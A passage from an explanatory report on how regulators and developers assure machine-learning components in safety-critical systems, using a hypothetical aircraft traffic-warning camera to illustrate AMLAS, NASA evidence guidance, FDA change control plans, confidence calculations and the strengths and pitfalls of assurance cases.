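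*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes recall documents explaining that the software avoided blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, it could determine that the car was in the way and should move. The fault may have been in the planning rules rather than a trained model, but either way, a feature meant to help in one situation caused harm in another.

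Waymo completed a correction in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the recorded school bus violations came after the correction. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026. The correction may have handled the incidents that engineers knew about but not similar ones. New encounters with buses would have been a better test than replaying the old incidents.

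### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a way to avoid a full review of every update. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
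- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The device has to keep its intended use, and any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

The camera's developer could write a similar plan for winter flying. It would permit retraining on snow and ice images, with the same network design and the same 15-second rule. The new version would have to handle 299 fresh winter encounters without a miss and perform at least as well as the old one in every other condition. Automatic avoidance would be outside the plan because it changes what the camera is for. A remedy for dead insects on the windscreen would also be outside the plan if nobody had considered the problem when writing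 it.

Frequent updates can undermine the test even if each version is tested on new encounters. If the developer submitted ten versions, all slightly worse than the target, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report failed ones.

The FAA has no equivalent for trained models, though it wants future assurance methods to include proportionate ways of checking revisions. Such a plan looks suitable for the camera, because the developer can directly test whether each revision meets the target. It would be much harder to justify for a function with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because no test in the protocol could run long enough to reveal that retraining had produced a bad version.

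## Combining the evidence and judging whether it is enough

When the developer of the traffic-warning camera applies for approval, it submits flight trials, simulations, label checks and perhaps a proof about the smaller network. None of these is enough alone, so the authority has to decide whether they are enough together. The developer sets out the reasoning in an assurance case, like the safety case that UL 4600 requires, for a specific use and environment. The case has to state both because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

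### Building the case with AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a six-stage method for assuring trained components. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a template of claims that the developer completes with evidence.

| Stage | Main claim | Example for the traffic-warning camera |
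|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Warn the pilot at least 15 seconds before the closest approach |
| Safety requirements | The model satisfies those requirements, restated in terms that engineers can measure | Detect an aircraft 20 pixels wide, in haze and in clear air |
| Data management | The data for development and verification is sufficient | Images cover low sun and every permitted background |
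| Model learning | The way the developer built the model is sufficient | A log explains the choice of network and settings |
| Model verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen | Results from encounters flown for the test |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements once installed and throughout its operation | Warnings from the aircraft's computer arrive in time |

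The scoping claim is the top claim of the component's safety case and a supporting claim in the aircraft's. Hawkins and colleagues assume at this point that engineers derived the component's requirements correctly, and leave the proof to the system's safety case. AMLAS can organise the argument that the camera misses no more than 1 encounter in 100. The aircraft's safety case has to show that 1 in 100 is strict enough, which depends on how well pilots look out. If pilots relax more than expected, the aircraft would miss its target even if the camera's case were faultless.

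AMLAS also requires the developer to hide the verification data from the people who train the model, because developers can nearly always retrain a model to handle one known failure without fixing others of the same kind. A separate team collects the data and tries to make the model fail in realistic ways. The resulting data set is deliberately difficult, so it is good for finding faults but not for measuring the average miss rate. The camera therefore also needs to be tested on representative encounters.

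*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes when it detects a pedestrian, and notes that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. A complete set shows that the developer did the work AMLAS calls for, but a reviewer still has to judge whether each piece is good enough.

### Checking the case against NASA's list

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary for trained components in aircraft. It defines evidence as a record together with a statement of fact that somebody can check. Flight logs, for example, become evidence only when the developer states a fact about them, such as that the camera missed none of 299 encounters in haze, and a reviewer can confirm it from the logs.

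Comparing the list with an AMLAS case exposes several likely gaps. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the claim that the computer used for testing represents the one in the aircraft. The NASA researchers want performance figures for the model during training, the finished model and the version that runs on the aircraft. They also suggest checking that every requirement refers to at least one condition in the operational design domain and that every condition appears in at least one requirement. If the developer has added windscreen condition to the domain but no requirement mentions it, the requirements don't specify how well the camera must work through a dirty windscreen.

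The NASA researchers also want evidence that the component does its job and that it doesn't contribute to harm. A case based only on miss rates would leave out false warnings and what the camera reports in fog too thick for its operating domain.

However, neither document gives the reviewer a threshold for sufficient evidence. Agogino and colleagues leave for later work how to determine criticality and how much evidence a given criticality requires. They also acknowledge that measures of a model's performance are hard to relate to safety objectives, and that test data is only a substitute for the conditions of real use.

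### The case for the traffic-warning camera

Suppose the developer has gathered the evidence described so far and every result was favourable. The main part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What it shows | Remaining doubt | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1 miss in 100 is strict enough | Simulator study of pilots with and without the camera | Whether pilots look out less when they have it | Habits may change over months | How long had the pilots used the camera? |
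| The domain includes every condition that matters | Experts' list, compared with silent running | Known failures fit the listed conditions | A condition that nobody has met, such as ice on the windscreen | Which failures did the list not explain? |
| The labels are correct | Satellite positions from both aircraft | Where each aircraft was, and when | A clock error common to all flights | Who checked the clocks, and against what? |
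| The camera misses at most 1 encounter in 100, in haze and in clear air | 299 independent encounters in each, without a miss | The limit holds at 95% confidence | Luck, or encounters that were too alike | How many separate flights were there? |
| It also works on collision courses | Simulation, and a proof about the smaller network | A warning follows if the vision network measures accurately enough | Accuracy on a real collision course | Were the errors in flight smaller than the proof assumed? |
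| The installed version behaves like the tested one | The same test set, run on the aircraft's computer | The answers match on those images | Other images | Has someone explained every difference? |
| False warnings are rare enough | 3,000 hours of silent running | About one per 100 hours | How pilots will react to them | At what rate do pilots start ignoring warnings? |

The claims depend on one another. For example, if a clock error made every warning look two seconds earlier than it was, some warnings that counted as successes came too late. The measured miss rate would then be too low, and flying more encounters would not correct it.

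### How doubt changes the result

Suppose the assessor has three doubts about the claimed miss rate of 1%: a 5% chance that the true rate is higher and the camera passed the test by luck, a 3% chance that the domain omits something important, and a 2% chance that the labels are seriously wrong. The first figure comes from the 299 encounters, and the other two are judgements. An assessor who began by treating all miss rates as equally likely would put the first at almost the same value, 4.9%.

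The chance that at least one of these problems exists is at most the sum of their individual chances, 10%. If the problems were independent, it would be 9.7%, so the sum would overstate it only slightly.

Bishop and colleagues derived a conservative rule for such a case. Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the chance that the argument for it is unsound. Without further evidence, the worst case is again a system that always fails. The probability of failure is then at most

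x × 1 + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy

For the camera this is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109. A case that claims a miss rate of 1% therefore supports a rate no better than 10.9%, or about 1 encounter in 9. With one relevant encounter per 100 hours and a pilot who misses 1 in 10, the failure condition could occur about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, eleven times its limit.

A better camera would hardly help, because if the claimed miss rate were 0.1% and the doubts stayed the same, the result would be 10.1%. The supported figure can never be lower than the doubt. Bishop and colleagues consider the rule too conservative to be useful when it relies on prior belief alone. In one of their examples, an expert who wants to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 must be 99.91% confident that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000.

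The developer can improve the result by reducing the doubts or by showing that the camera would still be fairly good if the argument were unsound. If an unsound argument means a miss rate of at most w, the formula becomes

x × w + (1 − x) × y

The test provides such a limit for statistical doubt. A camera that misses 1 encounter in 20 has about a 2 in 10 million chance of completing 299 independent encounters without a miss, so a camera that passed a sound test is very unlikely to be that bad. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this effect.

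The same reasoning doesn't work for doubts about the domain and the labels, because Bishop and colleagues' result for failure-free tests requires representative tests and perfect judgement of the outcomes. Limiting these doubts requires evidence other than the arranged encounters. In 3,000 hours of silent running, the camera would have about 30 natural encounters, which engineers could check against the traffic receiver. If the camera missed none, its miss rate would be below about 1 in 10 at 95% confidence, at least for traffic that the receiver can detect.

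| Situation | Supported miss rate |
|---|---|
| Doubts of 5%, 3% and 2%, with no limit on the unsound case | 10.9% |
| Statistical doubt removed by far more flying | 6.0% |
| All doubts reduced to 1% in total | 2.0% |
| Original doubts, with limits of 1 miss in 20 for statistics and 1 in 10 for domain and labels | 1.7% |

The limit from silent running has 5% doubt of its own. If this is independent of the other doubts, it raises the last figure to about 1.9%. That is still above the target, but it is almost six times lower than 10.9% and required no change to the camera. More arranged encounters would have helped less, because they can't reduce doubts about the domain or labels.

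The exact percentages are not very reliable, since nobody can tell a 3% doubt about the domain from a 6% one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) goes further and argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. The calculation is more useful for finding which doubts matter most and what kind of evidence would reduce them.

### Whether assurance cases help or mislead

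Critics of assurance cases worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. The developer writes the case and wants approval, so naturally tends to collect favourable evidence and stop looking once there is enough. The best-known example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

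Quantifying confidence doesn't necessarily prevent such bias. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reports that Graydon and Holloway studied 12 proposed ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case and, by altering the proposers' own examples, found that all 12 could give implausible results. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate measures of confidence to make a weak argument look rigorous.

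Supporters reply that writing down an argument exposes gaps that readers would miss in a pile of documents. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a case based on the claim that a system "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if nobody counts the failures along the way. The evidence has to be N successive tests without a failure, and no other failures. The camera's developer could make the same mistake by reporting 299 clean encounters and leaving out two earlier misses.

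Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a danger, so they make the search for objections, which they call defeaters, part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because the developer tested an earlier version of the network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a pilot's report of an aircraft that the camera missed. The developer has to answer each defeater, change the system or the case, or record any remaining doubt and decide openly whether to accept it.

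They also suggest that a different team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. This task is easier because one strong objection is enough. For the camera, the team might concentrate on white gliders, low sun or a pilot who has stopped looking outside.

There is little evidence yet that this works better than ordinary review. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success with the approach in engineer training and research projects, but had not yet evaluated it in industry. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and depend on who is reviewing. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording why the team dismissed each objection, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

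An assurance case therefore seems worthwhile for making doubts visible, but an authority shouldn't rely on the developer to find them all. Britain's nuclear safety principles, which Bishop and colleagues quote, require that people independent of the supplier check the finished software and that the test programme be independently assessed. The same checks would suit the camera, especially if the independent team could fly some encounters it chose itself.

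### How reviews go wrong

Reviewers can overestimate the strength of the evidence when the same data supports several claims. For example, the 299 encounters in haze may appear in the camera's case as evidence of its miss rate, as a check on the simulator and as a sign that the domain is complete. A clock error would then affect all three. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being unsound have a 1% chance of both being unsound if they are independent, but a 10% chance if they share their only weakness. Reviewers can find such dependence by tracing each claim back to the flights, instruments and people behind it.

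Reviewers may also take evidence about the process as evidence about behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. A value close to 1 means that the evidence strongly favours the claim, and a value near 0 means that it would be about as likely either way. Suppose 95% of developers with a good camera have complete training records, and so do 90% of those with a bad one. Complete records then score only 0.03. A run of 299 clean encounters is much more informative. A camera that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of achieving it and one that misses 1 in 50 has a 0.24% chance, so as evidence for the better camera over the worse one, the run scores 0.99.

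Complete records are still necessary, because without them nobody could trust the results from the 299 encounters. AMLAS separates the two kinds of evidence. Verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the arguments about data and training support confidence in those results. A reviewer should object if a developer uses training records to make up for missing test results.

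A third mistake is to draw a stronger conclusion than the source allows. The developer might have a proof that small changes in brightness don't affect a detection, and cite it as evidence that the camera works in rain. Hawkins and colleagues reject this kind of inference because a limit on changes to pixel values has little bearing on rain. Zheng and colleagues add that a model's strong benchmark score doesn't establish that the whole system behaves correctly. In the camera's case, the proof about the smaller network is the most likely to be overstated, because a summary may easily omit the condition that the vision network measures accurately enough.

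Small doubts about individual claims can also add up unnoticed in a long case. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and the assessor is 99% confident in each, the assessor can be only about 82% confident that all of them are true. Reviewers who check one claim at a time may accept every claim without noticing the combined doubt.

### The reviewer's options

If the evidence isn't sufficient but the doubt concerns particular conditions, the authority can approve the system for a narrower domain. For example, excluding flights in icing conditions would remove the doubt about ice on the windscreen. Pilots or a monitor must be able to apply the restriction, and the camera must still be useful within it. Excluding haze would meet neither requirement, because visibility is hard to measure in flight and pilots most need help in haze.

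Another option is to lower the criticality of the function. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that someone who is 90% confident that a system meets one integrity level might, with some further assumptions, be 99% confident that it exceeds the level below. But the developer can't simply assign the camera a lower criticality, because criticality depends on what happens when the camera fails. The authority could approve it as an aid that earns no credit in the aircraft's safety assessment. Pilots would still have to be able to spot traffic without the camera as well as they do now, and most of the evidence would then concern false warnings and whether pilots spend less time looking outside.

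Approval with conditions is often more practical, if each condition addresses a specific doubt. The authority could require every aircraft with the camera to carry a traffic receiver that also alerts the pilot. If the receiver fails to report 1 relevant aircraft in 20, and the camera misses those aircraft no more often than other traffic, a camera with a 10.9% miss rate would be good enough. Together, the two would miss about 1 encounter in 180 (0.109 × 0.05). A simpler second system helped in the same way at Sizewell B. Gliders without transponders remain the weak point, so the developer would have to test the camera on them separately.

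The authority could also limit the number of aircraft and require the developer to report every miss. In a fleet of 100 aircraft with about 300 encounters a year, a camera that misses 1 in 10 would reach the limit of eight misses in about three months. This condition also depends on the receiver or pilots' reports to reveal the misses.

The authority is right to refuse when a serious doubt remains that none of these measures would reduce. For example, the developer may have no record of where the test images came from or whether the network trained on them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, says that a case fails to establish its main claim if a significant doubt can be neither removed nor mitigated. It adds that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for what counts as sufficient. The authority and the developer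 should therefore agree on these thresholds before the trials.

Refusing approval also carries a risk, because a pilot without the camera fails to see one relevant aircraft per 1,000 hours. Even at the conservative miss rate of 10.9%, the pilot and camera together would miss about one per 9,000 hours if pilots kept looking out as before. But if the camera detected almost nothing and pilots had come to rely on it, they would be worse off than without it. An authority that refuses approval should therefore tell the developer which doubt was decisive and what evidence would resolve it. If the doubt was about missing image records, that evidence would be new test flights with the source of every image recorded.
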